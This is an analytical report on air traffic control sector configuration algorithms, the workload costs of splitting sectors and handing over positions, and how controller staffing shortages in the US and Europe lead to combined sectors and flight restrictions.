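In 2008, Bloem and Kopardekar proposed a greedy algorithm, which takes the best immediate step without looking ahead. To use as few positions as possible, it repeatedly merged neighboring sectors with spare capacity, ignoring the drawbacks of changing configurations. In simulations it left significantly fewer sectors open, but the reduction was smaller when it could merge sectors only within the same area of specialization.

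Bloem and Gupta tested a similar greedy rule that respects the number of available positions. They also tested "rollouts", a method that simulates what would happen if the greedy rule took over from each possible next configuration. Their 19 test cases used traffic from three Thursdays in February 2007 in the eight areas of Cleveland Center.

| Method | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
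| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors' actual configurations | 22% | 117% |
| Greedy rule | 17% | 110% |
| Rollouts | 1% | 16% |

The supervisors' 22 percent is weaker evidence against their decisions than it seems. They were not trying to minimize this formula, whose weights Bloem and Gupta had not tuned, and they may have had good reasons that it leaves out, such as a trainee's schedule. The algorithms were also given the exact uncertainty in the simulated traffic. On average, only about three configurations had the right number of positions at any step, so there was little room for clever planning.

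A computer may be more useful where there are more configurations to choose from. For a hypothetical area with 11 sectors and 8,362 configurations, exact dynamic programming had not finished after ten hours. Rollouts took 97 seconds per step, well within the 15 minutes available, and their cost function values were on average 18 percent lower than the greedy rule's. But no supervisor has worked such an area, so nobody knows how well one would do.

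### What practitioners want

Controllers have to work in the configurations that an algorithm produces. In *Operational Dynamic Configuration Analysis*, Lai and Zelinski (2010) report that air traffic experts interviewed by Gupta and colleagues wanted sector combinations that controllers know well, little change from one configuration to the next, and roughly the same number of sectors open at the same time each week.

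Lai and Zelinski checked how far real operations fit this picture, using records from Kansas City Center for February 8, 2007. They found 78 reconfigurations among 74 different configurations. Many of the configurations were brief intermediate steps, and 53 different ones remained after they removed any that lasted less than two minutes. That is still a lot for one day, but the center has six areas that change independently, each with 9 to 16 reconfigurations.

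The reconfigurations were small, changing 2.8 sectors on average, and 63 percent involved only two. The number of open sectors ranged from 7 to 35 and closely followed the number of aircraft, with a correlation above 0.95. Most changes came between 08:00 and 13:00, as traffic built up, and between 19:00 and 02:00, as it declined. During the busy afternoon supervisors mostly kept the same configuration, and one lasted more than three hours.

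So continuity seems to mean keeping each change small more than making few changes. This evidence is from a single day, though, and the records don't show why supervisors made each change. Some changes were for breaks or training.

### The Reims experiments

Splitting an overloaded sector requires another team, and an elementary sector cannot be split. In the Reims experiments, part of SESAR, Bedouet and colleagues looked for ways to share the traffic better among the teams already working. They took the real opening scheme for June 26, 2015, a very busy day, and kept the same number of sectors open in each period. Within that limit, they searched for configurations that would spread the workload more evenly and send fewer flights across internal boundaries.

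Their method starts by ranking the conventional configurations. It then improves the best ones by randomly moving small blocks of airspace between sectors, accepting some moves that make them worse to avoid getting stuck. A second round of moves tidies up awkward sector shapes. For this, an expert from Reims had divided the airspace into 42 blocks instead of the usual 21. Finally, a shortest-path calculation like the one in the worked example joins the configurations into a plan for the day.

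In a period with six open sectors, the first round reduced the measure of uneven workload from 16.0 to 2.4, but controllers would find the sector shapes hard to work. After the second round, the measure was 8.4, about half the original. Over the whole day, the final plan made the workload 12.9 percent more even than the real scheme did and reduced transfers between sectors by 3.4 percent. When the researchers replaced the flight plans with the paths that aircraft actually flew, the workload was still 12 percent more even.

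The plan changed about as much over the day as the real scheme did. Choosing the most even configuration in every period would have balanced the workload better still, but with far too many changes. The definition of a change matters here because Bedouet and colleagues gave no penalty to a simple merge or split, while Bloem and colleagues penalize both. By a second measure, based on the shapes of the sectors, the plan had two abrupt changes that the real scheme did not.

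The experiment also did not measure whether a more even workload would increase capacity or reduce the number of controllers needed. Controllers would have to approve some of the new sectors and be trained to work them. The example included a conventional sector that controllers seldom use because it is too large to see clearly on their screens.

### NASA's test of OASIS

NASA put Bloem's algorithm into OASIS, a tablet tool that proposes up to three two-hour plans for sectors and second controllers. The supervisor can accept, edit or ignore a plan. In January 2013, eight retired FAA staff from Cleveland Center tried it on four scenarios for Area 4: a normal morning, a normal evening, a workstation closed for maintenance, and a storm that pushed extra traffic into the area.

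Each participant first wrote a plan for every scenario without the tool, then judged the tool's plans for the same traffic, and finally chose one and edited it. They rated how acceptable the plans were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Plan | Average rating |
| --- | --- |
| Participant's own | 4.1 |
| Best of the tool's plans | 4.4 |
| Tool's plan after editing | 4.3 |

Participants judged the tool's plans at least as good as their own, though the tool's small lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Except in the maintenance scenario, the tool's plans matched the participants' own configurations only about half the time, and they involved fewer changes. Seven of the eight participants said the tool proposed useful configurations they had not considered.

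The comparison favored the tool somewhat, because it compared the best of up to three of the tool's plans with the one plan each participant had written. The order was also the same for everyone, so participants already knew the traffic when they saw the tool's plans. Nobody controlled traffic under any of the plans, so the ratings are expert opinions, not measurements of workload or safety.

Editing brought no gain, but the average was already 4.4 out of 5, which left little room for improvement, and participants kept 80 to 90 percent of each plan. They still liked being able to edit, and listed many factors the tool ignored, including how skilled each controller was, who was on a break, and turbulence, which can drive many pilots to the same altitudes. They also wanted relief briefings finished 15 minutes before traffic increased, and a second controller to stay until a merge or split was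 complete. Much of this matters only with real colleagues on a real shift, so the test probably understates the value of editing.

Bambos and Bloem (2013) argue that the gaps in the model are also a reason to offer more than one plan. A plan that scores slightly worse may do better on a factor the formula leaves out. Participants who could choose from three plans picked each of them fairly often, but some found three too many to compare. Lee and colleagues suggested trying two.

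Plans for the storm scenario tended to get lower ratings. Early in the scenario, too few controllers were on duty for the traffic, which made it hard to find an adequate configuration for that period. Average ratings for the scenario were still high, both for the participants' own plans and for the tool's best plans.

### Better forecasts and tools in use

All these methods need a forecast of workload, and the number of aircraft is a crude one. Bloem and Gupta cite research by Gianazza and others that trained neural networks on past traffic and sector configurations, on the theory that supervisors' decisions to split and merge sectors show what they consider too much or too little work. Staffing shortages can also affect those decisions. If a supervisor leaves a busy sector whole because nobody is free to open another, the network can learn to treat that load as acceptable.

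Some European centers have tools that let staff test a configuration before using it. EUROCONTROL's Maastricht center, which handles upper airspace over the Benelux countries and northwest Germany, has a system called iFMP that can simulate combining or splitting sectors and opening military areas. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) describes work to predict flight paths better up to six hours before aircraft arrive, which should improve the forecast count in each sector. The Belgian provider skeyes has a tool called TCAST, which predicts controllers' workload from both the amount and complexity of traffic. *Implementation of TCAST* (Simion) also lists simulating scenarios and sharing the sector configuration with Europe's Network Manager as benefits of the tool.

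CODA's *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2025) is meant to predict the tasks controllers will have to do. *Predictive Sectorization and Bayesian Optimized Consensus for Admission Control* (2026) uses machine learning to choose the sectors directly. Its model divides the airspace into a grid of equal rectangles, choosing the number of rows and columns based on 23 features of the traffic, such as its density and mix of altitudes. The design is for autonomous aircraft that agree among themselves whether another may enter. Human controllers would find it harder to use because a new grid could change every boundary at once.

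*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* gives an example of a plan that uses as few sectors as possible without an overload. The program keeps two pieces of en route airspace merged for 94 of 96 time steps and splits them for the other two to avoid an overload. In a real center, a controller would have to take over the second sector, learn its traffic and give it back almost immediately.

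## What it costs to change the configuration

Opening a second sector adds to a busy controller's work until the change is complete, and only then reduces it. This is why algorithms like Bloem and Gupta's penalize each change. A realistic penalty depends on what people have to do during a change and how often they make mistakes.

### The steps of a split

Suppose one controller is working West High and East High as a single sector, and the supervisor decides to open East High separately.

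1. The supervisor calls in a controller who is qualified on East High and sets a time for the change.
2. The newcomer reads the status displays, listens to the radio and watches the traffic.
3. The newcomer sets up a second workstation with East High's map, frequency, telephone lines and flight data.
4. The busy controller briefs the newcomer on the aircraft in East High and on any plans or agreements that affect them.
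5. The busy controller hands off each of those aircraft and tells its pilot to change frequency. The newcomer accepts it and answers the pilot's first call.
6. Neighboring sectors start sending East High's handoffs and telephone calls to the new position.
7. Both controllers check that every aircraft is on the right frequency.

When a busy sector is split, its controller has to brief a colleague and move aircraft to a new frequency, despite having the least time to do it. *Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (Fassert and Bezzina, 2007) reports that briefings between controllers at a London control center averaged 45 seconds with a checklist. With the 2007 values of the workload equation, a controller with 16 aircraft in the example sector has about 13 seconds a minute to spare. If the sector gains another aircraft every two minutes, the controller needs nearly four and a half minutes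 to fit in the briefing. By then there are 18 aircraft, and the controller is busy 92 percent of the time. Nine of the aircraft still have to change frequency. Robertson and colleagues used a stopwatch to time these changes, and found that starting a handoff and giving the pilot the new frequency takes 6.7 seconds, so nine aircraft need another minute of the controller's time.

A controller who starts splitting a sector at 12 aircraft has 27 seconds a minute to spare. The briefing takes less than two minutes, and the controller has to hand over only six aircraft.

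Late splits also appear in error reports. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) reviewed 1,965 cases from 2001 to 2004 in which US controllers let aircraft get too close together. In 74 of them, the investigator mentioned the briefing between controllers. Most of these involved one controller replacing another, but in 13 a controller had come to help by taking over some of the duties or part of the airspace. Typically the first controller had asked for help late, or the supervisor had been slow to send it or to order a split without being asked. Only two of the 13 errors came within ten minutes of the responsible controller taking the position. This is consistent with that controller already being at work when the traffic built up, though 13 cases are too few to support much more.

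### What a newcomer has to learn

Position relief, which European controllers call a handover, raises the same difficulty even though the airspace stays the same. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) states that relief unavoidably adds work, and warns controllers not to rush or let anyone rush them.

The FAA's required checklist covers facts that one controller can tell another. The incoming controller also has to build what controllers call "the picture", an understanding of where each aircraft is going and what has to happen next. Bailey and colleagues describe an idealized sequence for this, adapted from work by EUROCONTROL researchers. The newcomer starts from how the sector normally looks, updates that with the radar and flight data, and works out the outgoing controller's plan. The newcomer then projects the plan forward, checks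 for conflicts that the briefing left out, and either adopts the plan or changes it. Someone who knows the sector well may rely on intuition instead of working out the colleague's plan, and so miss an aircraft that needs to turn in the next few minutes.

Controllers taking over a position need longer to understand the traffic than they think. In the London study, which NATS began in 1999, controllers estimated that they needed two minutes. In video recordings, the average for most senior controllers was 3.26 minutes. Without a checklist, their briefings lasted 25 seconds. In the United States, according to Bailey and colleagues, the outgoing controller generally watches the replacement for less than 30 seconds after the briefing. If the 3.26 minutes and the 30 seconds are both typical, many controllers leave nearly three minutes before their replacement fully understands the traffic. EUROCONTROL's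 *Hand-over/take-over of operational positions* (2004) advises outgoing controllers to stay available for a few minutes, particularly when the traffic is changing quickly.

When NATS introduced its handover checklist in a four-month trial, incoming controllers asked more questions and outgoing controllers passed on fewer incomplete plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, but four months is too short to be confident about such rare events.

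A handover briefing can be poor even when traffic is light. A Portuguese controller told Fassert and Bezzina about handing a sector with two aircraft in it to a colleague he had once trained. They chatted about football, and the colleague asked no questions. One aircraft had turned to avoid bad weather, and the other never reached the altitude it had been cleared to. Seconds after the colleague took over, the two aircraft were too close together.

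NATS also found a link between handover problems and the merging or splitting of sectors. If both controllers of a sector leave at once, nobody who remains knows the traffic. *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, a set of recommendations on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, advises against replacing both at once where possible. It also recommends that, if a split seems likely within ten minutes, controllers split the sector before they change over. A controller who knows the traffic then divides it, rather than one who has just taken over.

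### Errors in the first ten minutes

For decades, US en route controllers made more errors in their first ten minutes on position than in any later ten-minute period. The obvious explanation is a poor briefing. Investigators listed the briefing as a cause in 455 of the 1,965 cases above, and 95 of those 455 errors happened in the first ten minutes. But investigators recorded what was wrong with the briefing in only a few dozen cases.

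Counting errors this way ignores how many controllers are still on position. Every controller works the first minutes after taking a position, but many have left an hour later, so fewer people remain to make late errors. Bailey (2012) corrected for this in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, using 1,397,206 records of time on position from six US centers in 2006, along with 290 errors. The table counts each controller once for every ten-minute period they began. It combines some of these periods and leaves out two errors made after more than two hours on position.

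| Minutes on position | Errors | Ten-minute periods begun | Errors per 100,000 periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–10 | 52 | 1,397,206 | 3.7 |
| 10–20 | 43 | 1,263,945 | 3.4 |
| 20–30 | 50 | 1,158,270 | 4.3 |
| 30–60 | 85 | 2,591,109 | 3.3 |
| 60–90 | 47 | 1,140,595 | 4.1 |
| 90–120 | 11 | 327,109 | 3.4 |

The early peak almost disappears. Bailey suggested that 14 of the 52 earliest errors might still be due to position relief, because the error rate falls after the first ten minutes. That estimate uses rates rounded to 4 and 3 per 100,000. With the unrounded rates, the estimate is only four or five errors, which could easily be due to chance.

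However, a flat error rate doesn't prove that position relief is harmless. Controllers usually replace each other when traffic is light, so the first ten minutes should be easier than average. If errors are just as common then, taking over may well add risk that the light traffic offsets. Bailey's records don't include traffic, so they can't show whether it does. They are even weaker evidence that splits are safe, because supervisors tend to order splits as traffic rises.

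### Moving boundaries during a shift

NASA tested a more flexible kind of reconfiguration, in which the sector boundaries move. Jung, Lee and colleagues, in *Effect of Dynamic Sector Boundary Changes on Air Traffic Controllers*, analyzed a May 2009 simulation of four high-altitude sectors in Kansas City Center, two with too much traffic and two with room for more. Three algorithms drew new boundaries to even out the aircraft counts. Each algorithm ran in four one-hour scenarios with three boundary changes per run, for 36 changes in all. Controllers saw the new boundaries only three minutes before they took effect, and had to complete the necessary handoffs in that time.

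Controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the ratings with those from the same traffic under fixed boundaries.

| | Fixed boundaries | Moving boundaries | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within three minutes of a change | 4.38 | 5.12 | 16.9% |
| Between changes | 4.58 | 5.16 | 12.7% |

The algorithms evened out the aircraft counts, but average workload rose and stayed higher between changes. Jung and colleagues link the lasting increase to two faults in the new sectors. Some boundaries ran closer to places where routes cross, and more flights spent less than a minute in a sector, which adds handoffs for little benefit. The changes were also only 15 to 30 minutes apart, so controllers had little time to get used to each layout. Workload may still have fallen somewhat for the busiest controllers, since the average covers four sectors.

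Larger changes raised workload more. The researchers' fitted line shows workload during the change rising by about 2 percent when a sector's volume changed by 10 percent, and by 24 percent when it changed by 50 percent, though individual changes varied widely around that line. Larger shifts of airspace also moved more aircraft, so the researchers couldn't separate the effort of learning new boundaries from the effort of making handoffs. In a related analysis of the same simulation, NASA's researchers found that the change in volume predicted workload better than the number of aircraft in the sector did. The number of aircraft gained or lost best predicted whether controllers found a change acceptable.

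### More preparation and better tools

*Benefits and Feasibility of the Flexible Airspace Management Concept* (Lee, Brasil and colleagues, 2011) describes a second simulation, run in August 2010, that went much better. It used groups of four and seven Kansas City sectors in which storms had pushed traffic together. In half of the 12 runs, planners could only reroute aircraft. In the other half, they first chose new sector boundaries from eight prepared options, then rerouted aircraft if a sector was still too full.

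| | Rerouting only | New boundaries, then rerouting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft rerouted per run | 93.3 | 65.2 |
| Extra distance per aircraft, averaged over all traffic | 2.05 nautical miles | 0.26 nautical miles |
| Average number of aircraft in the test sectors | 75.7 | 81.9 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Controllers rated the changes highly acceptable, and the supervisors and traffic managers found them fairly easy to carry out.

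Several things had changed since 2009. Controllers now saw the new boundaries five minutes ahead instead of three, which had sometimes been too short. Participants had adjusted half of the layouts by hand. The analysis covered one boundary change per run instead of three. The equipment also removed much of the work that makes an ordinary split slow. Every aircraft had a data link that changed its frequency automatically, pilots didn't have to check in, and controllers briefed each other only about aircraft that were off their planned paths or in conflict near a boundary. Most traffic was in level flight above 34,000 feet. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these were ideal conditions. The results provide little information about a center where controllers have to transfer each aircraft by radio.

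The planners needed more notice than the controllers did. They wanted over 30 minutes to choose a layout and carry it out, and would have preferred three options to eight. Based on the 2009 results, Lee and colleagues also recommend changing the boundaries of several sectors no more than about once an hour, unless traffic makes it necessary. Controllers had coped with most changes made every five to thirty minutes, but each change took a lot of coordination.

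### Why the best layouts are the hardest to adopt

An algorithm that can draw sectors anywhere can fit them closely to the traffic. But when the traffic shifts, the next layout may be very different, so controllers have to hand over a lot of airspace and many aircraft to each other. Zelinski and Lai, in *Comparing Methods for Dynamic Airspace Configuration*, measured this trade-off for seven design methods. They simulated a day in Kansas City Center's upper airspace with twice the real traffic and three successive layouts. The table compares each method with a simplified version of the center's real configurations.

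| Method | Delay | Airspace moved | Aircraft moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CombineSplit | +57% | +11% | −11% |
| FlightLevel | −25% | −12% | +2% |
| DAU Slices | −23% | +18% | +56% |
| Graph-based | −18% | +29% | +85% |
| SectorFlow | −30% | +56% | +112% |
| CellGeoSect | −68% | +55% | +90% |
| Voronoi | −58% | +100% | +176% |

The first three methods reuse parts of the existing sectors, and the other four design sectors from scratch. The two that reduced delay most both moved far more airspace and aircraft than the real configurations did, but more movement didn't always mean less delay. The graph-based method moved a lot and reduced delay only a little, while FlightLevel, which divides the airspace by altitude, reduced delay by a quarter with hardly any extra movement. However, FlightLevel also more than doubled the number of flights that spent under two minutes in a sector, which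 may make its layouts impractical.

No controllers took part, so the inference from aircraft moved to workload rests on the 2009 simulation. The measure of aircraft moved gives an aircraft gained five times the weight of one lost, on the assumption that learning about new traffic is the hard part. This may understate the work involved in a late split, when the overloaded controller is the one giving up aircraft.

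### Act early, change little

Supervisors should reconfigure before the rush and change as little as possible. But forecasts are less accurate further ahead, so a supervisor who acts too early may prepare for a rush that never comes. Calling in the second controller early and then waiting for a lull to move the aircraft can reduce that risk. In real reconfigurations, a sector on average gains about two aircraft and loses two, which suggests that supervisors already choose small changes and quiet moments.

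As with adding and removing a second planner, the supervisor needs a higher threshold for splitting a sector than for merging it back. If the forecast for the example sector hovers around 13 aircraft, a supervisor who splits above 13 and merges below 13 will keep switching between the two configurations. Another supervisor avoids this by splitting at 14, when the equation gives a workload of 66 percent, and merging only below 10, when the workload would be under 45 percent.

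| | 08:00 | 08:15 | 08:30 | 08:45 | 09:00 | 09:15 | 09:30 | 09:45 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 11 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 12 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| Sectors open, one threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sectors open, two thresholds | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first supervisor makes six changes in under two hours, and the second makes two. The second uses 45 more minutes of controller time but avoids four rounds of briefings and frequency changes.

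The strongest evidence is for keeping changes small, although much of it comes from one simulation of four sectors. Support for acting early comes from a few error reports, the views of participants in NASA's simulations and simple arithmetic, which all agree. The burden of each change is a logical reason to use separate thresholds, but no published experiment appears to have tested them. The best gap between the thresholds will depend on how many controllers the center can spare.

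## How staff shortages reduce the number of open sectors

A supervisor can split a sector before a rush only if a controller qualified on that airspace is free to take half of it. If nobody is, the sectors stay combined while traffic builds. The combined sector reaches its limit sooner than separate sectors would, so traffic managers delay or reroute flights to keep traffic within that limit. If the shortage lasts for months, the FAA and the airlines cut the number of scheduled flights.

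### How many controllers one open position needs

A position that is open around the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year. Controllers have days off, leave, training and breaks, and may not work a position for more than two hours at a time. *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025), a National Academies study requested by Congress, describes two ways to account for these limits.

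One method assumes that a controller works on position during 208 shifts a year, for an average of five hours per shift. That gives 1,040 hours a year, so staffing one position around the clock takes 8.4 controllers.

The other method, which the FAA developed with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), assumes that covering a position for eight hours takes 1.3 people, so three eight-hour shifts take 3.9 people a day. Multiplying this by an availability factor gives the number of employees needed. A five-day week alone makes the factor 1.4, and leave, training and other duties raise it further. The joint method uses a factor of 2.14, while the FAA's newest plan uses 1.87.

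| Assumptions | Controllers for one position |
| --- | --- |
| 3.9 people a day, factor of 1.87 | 7.3 |
| 3.9 people a day, factor of 2.14 | 8.3 |
| Five hours on position per shift, 208 shifts | 8.4 |
| Four hours on position per shift, 208 shifts | 10.5 |
| Two people on every shift, factor of 1.87 | 11.2 |

The fourth row is closest to current practice, because US controllers averaged 4.01 hours on position per shift in fiscal year 2025. The last row applies to a facility with only one position open. Such a facility can't roster 1.3 people, so it needs a second person on each shift to cover breaks. Larger facilities can share relief controllers among several positions.

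Neither method accounts for the rest that controllers need between shifts. When the FAA ordered longer rest periods in 2024, NATCA (2024) warned that the change could leave gaps in schedules, and that filling them with overtime would defeat its purpose.

### From a short roster to a delayed flight

Suppose an area opens five sectors from 06:00 to 22:00, with one controller each, and combines them into one sector overnight. That requires 88 hours on position a day. With the FAA's factor of 1.87 and 1.3 people per eight hours on position, the area needs 27 controllers. If it has only 20, it can cover about 66 hours. The night sector takes eight of those, leaving enough for an average of 3.6 sectors during the day.

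The supervisor can call people in on overtime, postpone training or do without second controllers. Overtime has become the usual remedy. According to the FAA's *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the overtime rate rose from 1.7 percent in 2013 to 7.3 percent in 2025, when overtime cost $259 million. When overtime isn't enough, some sectors stay combined even though traffic would normally justify splitting them.

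Merging two full sectors divided by a cut across the flow can reduce their combined capacity by a quarter, as the workload equation showed, for example from 60 flights an hour to 45. If 60 flights an hour are due to enter for two hours and 40 an hour after that, a queue of 30 flights builds up in the first two hours and takes another six to clear. The 360 flights that pass through in those eight hours wait a total of 120 hours, an average of 20 minutes each.

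European centers work the same way. When a center can't open enough sectors, EUROCONTROL's Network Manager holds flights on the ground and records a reason for the delay. Staffing and capacity are separate categories, but a shortage of controllers can be recorded under either. A center without enough people for a second sector can report a staffing problem or declare the lower capacity of the combined sector. The staffing category alone can therefore understate the effect of shortages.

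Even a few absences can matter at a single facility. *Why $148,000 pay can't fix the air traffic controller shortage* (John, 2026) describes a morning in September 2026 when eight of Sydney Airport's 49 controllers were unavailable and about a third of inbound flights ran late.

### Why controllers can't simply move

Controllers qualify one position at a time, and only for their own facility or area. A fully certified controller who transfers becomes a trainee again. According to the National Academies, requalifying can take a year and a half or more.

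New recruits take longer to certify. The FAA aims to certify en route trainees in three years, but the National Academies estimate that it takes at least 4.8 years on average, counting from the tentative job offer. For the largest terminal facilities, which handle traffic at and around airports, the average is 5.5 years, because most of their controllers first work at a smaller one.

A shortage also slows training. Certified controllers teach trainees on the job, so a facility with fewer certified controllers has fewer instructors. The facility may also keep trainees on the positions they already know because it needs them there, which leaves them less time to learn the others.

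Many recruits don't finish training. The FAA expected to hire 2,200 people in fiscal 2026 and to lose 951 during training, 743 of them at its academy. It expected retirements, promotions and other departures to bring total losses to 1,711.

### The American shortage at the end of 2026

In May 2026 the FAA set a target of 12,563 controllers. In April it had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 people in training, about 1,000 of whom had been certified elsewhere. By the end of September it had hired a record 2,235 trainees in the fiscal year.

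The size of the gap depends on the target and on who counts toward it. The previous target was 14,633.

| Who counts | Gap to new target | Gap to old target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified controllers only | About 1,560 | About 3,630 |
| Certified controllers and those requalifying after a transfer | About 560 | About 2,630 |

This is why Rogelberg still reported a shortage of more than 3,000 controllers on December 5, 2026, in *FAA has hired 2,000 air traffic controllers*.

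Lowering the availability factor from 2.14 to 1.87 accounts for roughly nine tenths of the reduction, since it would by itself bring the old target down to about 12,790. NATCA had no part in the new plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target*. The lower target may be more accurate, but it doesn't increase the number of controllers available to work.

The FAA forecasts 11,312 certified controllers at the end of fiscal 2028, about 1,250 short of even the new target. It argues that better scheduling could make up the difference by raising time on position from four hours a shift to five. There is room for improvement, since managers still draw up schedules by hand. In 2025 controllers spent an average of 2.3 hours per shift, excluding breaks, available for work but neither on position nor doing other duties. But some of that time presumably falls when traffic is light,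 and a controller who is free at 6 a.m. can't use that hour to open a sector at 5 p.m. Facilities also need some of it as a reserve for emergencies.

### Total numbers or allocation

The National Academies put much of the blame on uneven staffing. Since at least 2010, about 30 percent of FAA facilities have been staffed more than 10 percent below the targets of the FAA's traditional model, and about another 30 percent have been more than 10 percent above them. Nineteen of the largest facilities had fallen 15 percent below target. They make up 6 percent of facilities but serve airports with 40 percent of all delays.

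Voluntary transfers have done little to even out staffing between facilities. In an average year, 218 controllers left facilities that were at least 10 percent above target, but only 45 of them went to facilities more than 10 percent below. The committee recommended stronger incentives to move.

NATCA (2025) rejected the study, put the shortage at about 3,800 controllers and called the FAA's traditional staffing model the root cause. The committee answered that from 2013 to 2023 the FAA hired only about two thirds of the people the model called for, so the shortage doesn't show that the model was wrong. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the model was right, and the committee could not validate the traditional model or the joint one.

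The two models' estimates of the controllers needed to handle traffic are closer than their totals. Dividing each 2024 target by its availability factor gives about 6,730 controllers for a busy day under the traditional model and 6,840 under the joint one. The National Academies trace most of the remaining difference between the targets to time away from traffic. The joint model sets aside 336 hours a year per controller for training, meetings and other duties, while the traditional model sets aside 128. Records show that controllers actually spend about 200 hours on these duties. The traditional model assumes that the other 72 hours fit into quiet periods, but a facility that is already short of people may have few of them.

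The FAA's own figures for September 2025 show how uneven staffing remains, even against the lower target.

| Facilities | Target | Certified controllers | Share of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| En route | 5,068 | 4,362 | 86% |
| Busiest approach control facilities | 1,595 | 1,266 | 79% |
| Smaller towers without approach control | 1,780 | 1,650 | 93% |

Allocating controllers better could help busy approach control facilities, because some terminal facilities have people to spare. It can't do much for en route sectors, since the National Academies found no en route center more than 10 percent above its staffing target, and so no center has a surplus to send to another. The main problem in en route airspace is the total number of controllers, though better schedules would also help.

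### Three ways to cut traffic

The federal government shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, left controllers working without pay. Many were already working mandatory overtime and six-day weeks. In a commentary on fatigue, Cheng (2025) notes that delays from short staffing appeared immediately. By November, nearly half of the major facilities were short-staffed, according to John. The FAA then ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports, by 4 percent from November 7 and 6 percent from November 11. It had planned to reach 10 percent, but the shutdown ended on November 12. The FAA lifted the order on November 17. Capacity could return this quickly because the controllers were still qualified and only had to return to work.

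Newark's shortage has lasted much longer. In July 2024 the FAA moved responsibility for the airspace around the airport from its New York approach control facility to Philadelphia. Of the 33 controllers assigned to that airspace, known as Area C, 24 moved with it. In June 2025 the FAA limited Newark to 56 flights an hour during runway work and 68 afterward, compared with a normal limit of 77. *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025) attributes the limits to construction, staffing and equipment failures.

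| | June 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified controllers in Area C | 24 | 22 | 28 |
| Target for Area C | 38 | 46 | 46 |
| Hourly limit set or extended | 56, then 68 | 72 | 72 |

The September figures come from *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport* (2025), which raised the limit although Area C had two fewer certified controllers than in June. The limit therefore doesn't closely follow the number of certified controllers, and trainees and better equipment may have justified the increase instead. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief*, reports that the limit of 72 will last until October 30, 2027, and that 75 percent of arrivals were on time under it.

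At Kennedy and LaGuardia, the FAA lets airlines cut flights themselves. An airline there normally loses a takeoff or landing slot that it uses less than 80 percent of the time, which gives it a reason to keep flying even when it expects delays. Since 2023, a waiver has let airlines return slots temporarily without losing them. *Staffing-Related Relief Concerning Operations at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport* (2025) allowed them to return up to 10 percent and also covered affected flights between New York and Washington. The FAA keeps the returned slots at the New York airports empty and expects airlines to use larger aircraft where possible, so passenger numbers should fall less than flight numbers.

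Small cuts in flights can prevent a lot of delay. In the earlier example, removing 12 of the 120 flights in the two busy hours would reduce total waiting time from 120 hours to about 50. The FAA calculated that without the New York waiver, summer 2024 would have had 9 to 11 percent more flights than summer 2022 and 53 to 65 percent more delay.

In July 2025 the FAA said it did not expect to offer further broad relief after October 2026, but in June 2026 it extended the waiver for another year. By then the New York approach control facility had grown from 123 certified controllers to 129, which is 57 percent of its target of 226. The FAA says the facility needs 70 percent to handle the full traffic efficiently, and doesn't expect it to get there until after 2027.

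That 70 percent comes to 158 controllers. The FAA's May 2026 workforce plan sets full staffing for the same facility at 160, which is close to what the other document treats as the minimum for normal traffic. The facility already has 81 percent of the new target, but the FAA still considers it too short-staffed for a full schedule.

### Do restrictions keep safety constant?

The National Academies say that when the FAA is short of controllers, it limits traffic to what the available controllers can handle safely. The FAA (2025) likewise described the Newark limits as a way to maintain safety while reducing delays. If this is right, shortages make flying slower and less convenient but no more dangerous.

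Some evidence supports it. En route centers had 8.6 losses of separation per million operations in fiscal 2023, compared with an average of 10.3 from 2017 to 2019. The National Academies also found that the rate of serious runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, was similar in 2022 and 2023 to before the pandemic.

But the separation figures cover only en route centers, and some of the worst shortages are at approach control facilities. Serious runway incursions are too rare for a modest change in risk to show up in the count. If about 20 happen in a typical year, the count will often move by four or five through chance, enough to hide a 20 percent rise in the underlying risk. The committee declined to draw conclusions about controllers from these trends because it lacked the FAA's more detailed safety data.

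Despite restrictions, traffic per controller at en route centers rose by 24 percent between 2010 and 2024, according to the National Academies. Better equipment, combined sectors and longer hours may each have absorbed some of the increase.

Overtime is the strongest reason for doubt. The FAA's workforce plan says that when staff are short, the agency can reduce traffic, use mandatory overtime, or do both. When overtime covers a shortage, the agency does not have to reduce traffic. The plan also says that recent overtime far exceeds any reasonable level and that chronic overtime causes fatigue. According to a NATCA figure cited in Aerospace America, 41 percent of controllers work ten-hour days, six days a week. However, overtime is only a rough measure of understaffing, because well-staffed facilities also use a lot of it. Many controllers also work shifts that start earlier each day and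 leave too little time for sleep, and the committee could not separate the effects of those schedules from those of shortages.

Combining positions can reduce safety before any flight restriction takes effect. According to Air Cargo Next, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told a Senate subcommittee that a shortage of certified controllers means combined positions and divided attention. The National Academies committee had the same concern. A supervisor can combine two positions immediately, but a limit on flights takes time to reduce the traffic already in the air. Restrictions are also a response to recognized shortages, and LaGuardia's tower was staffed according to its schedule on the night of the 2026 collision.

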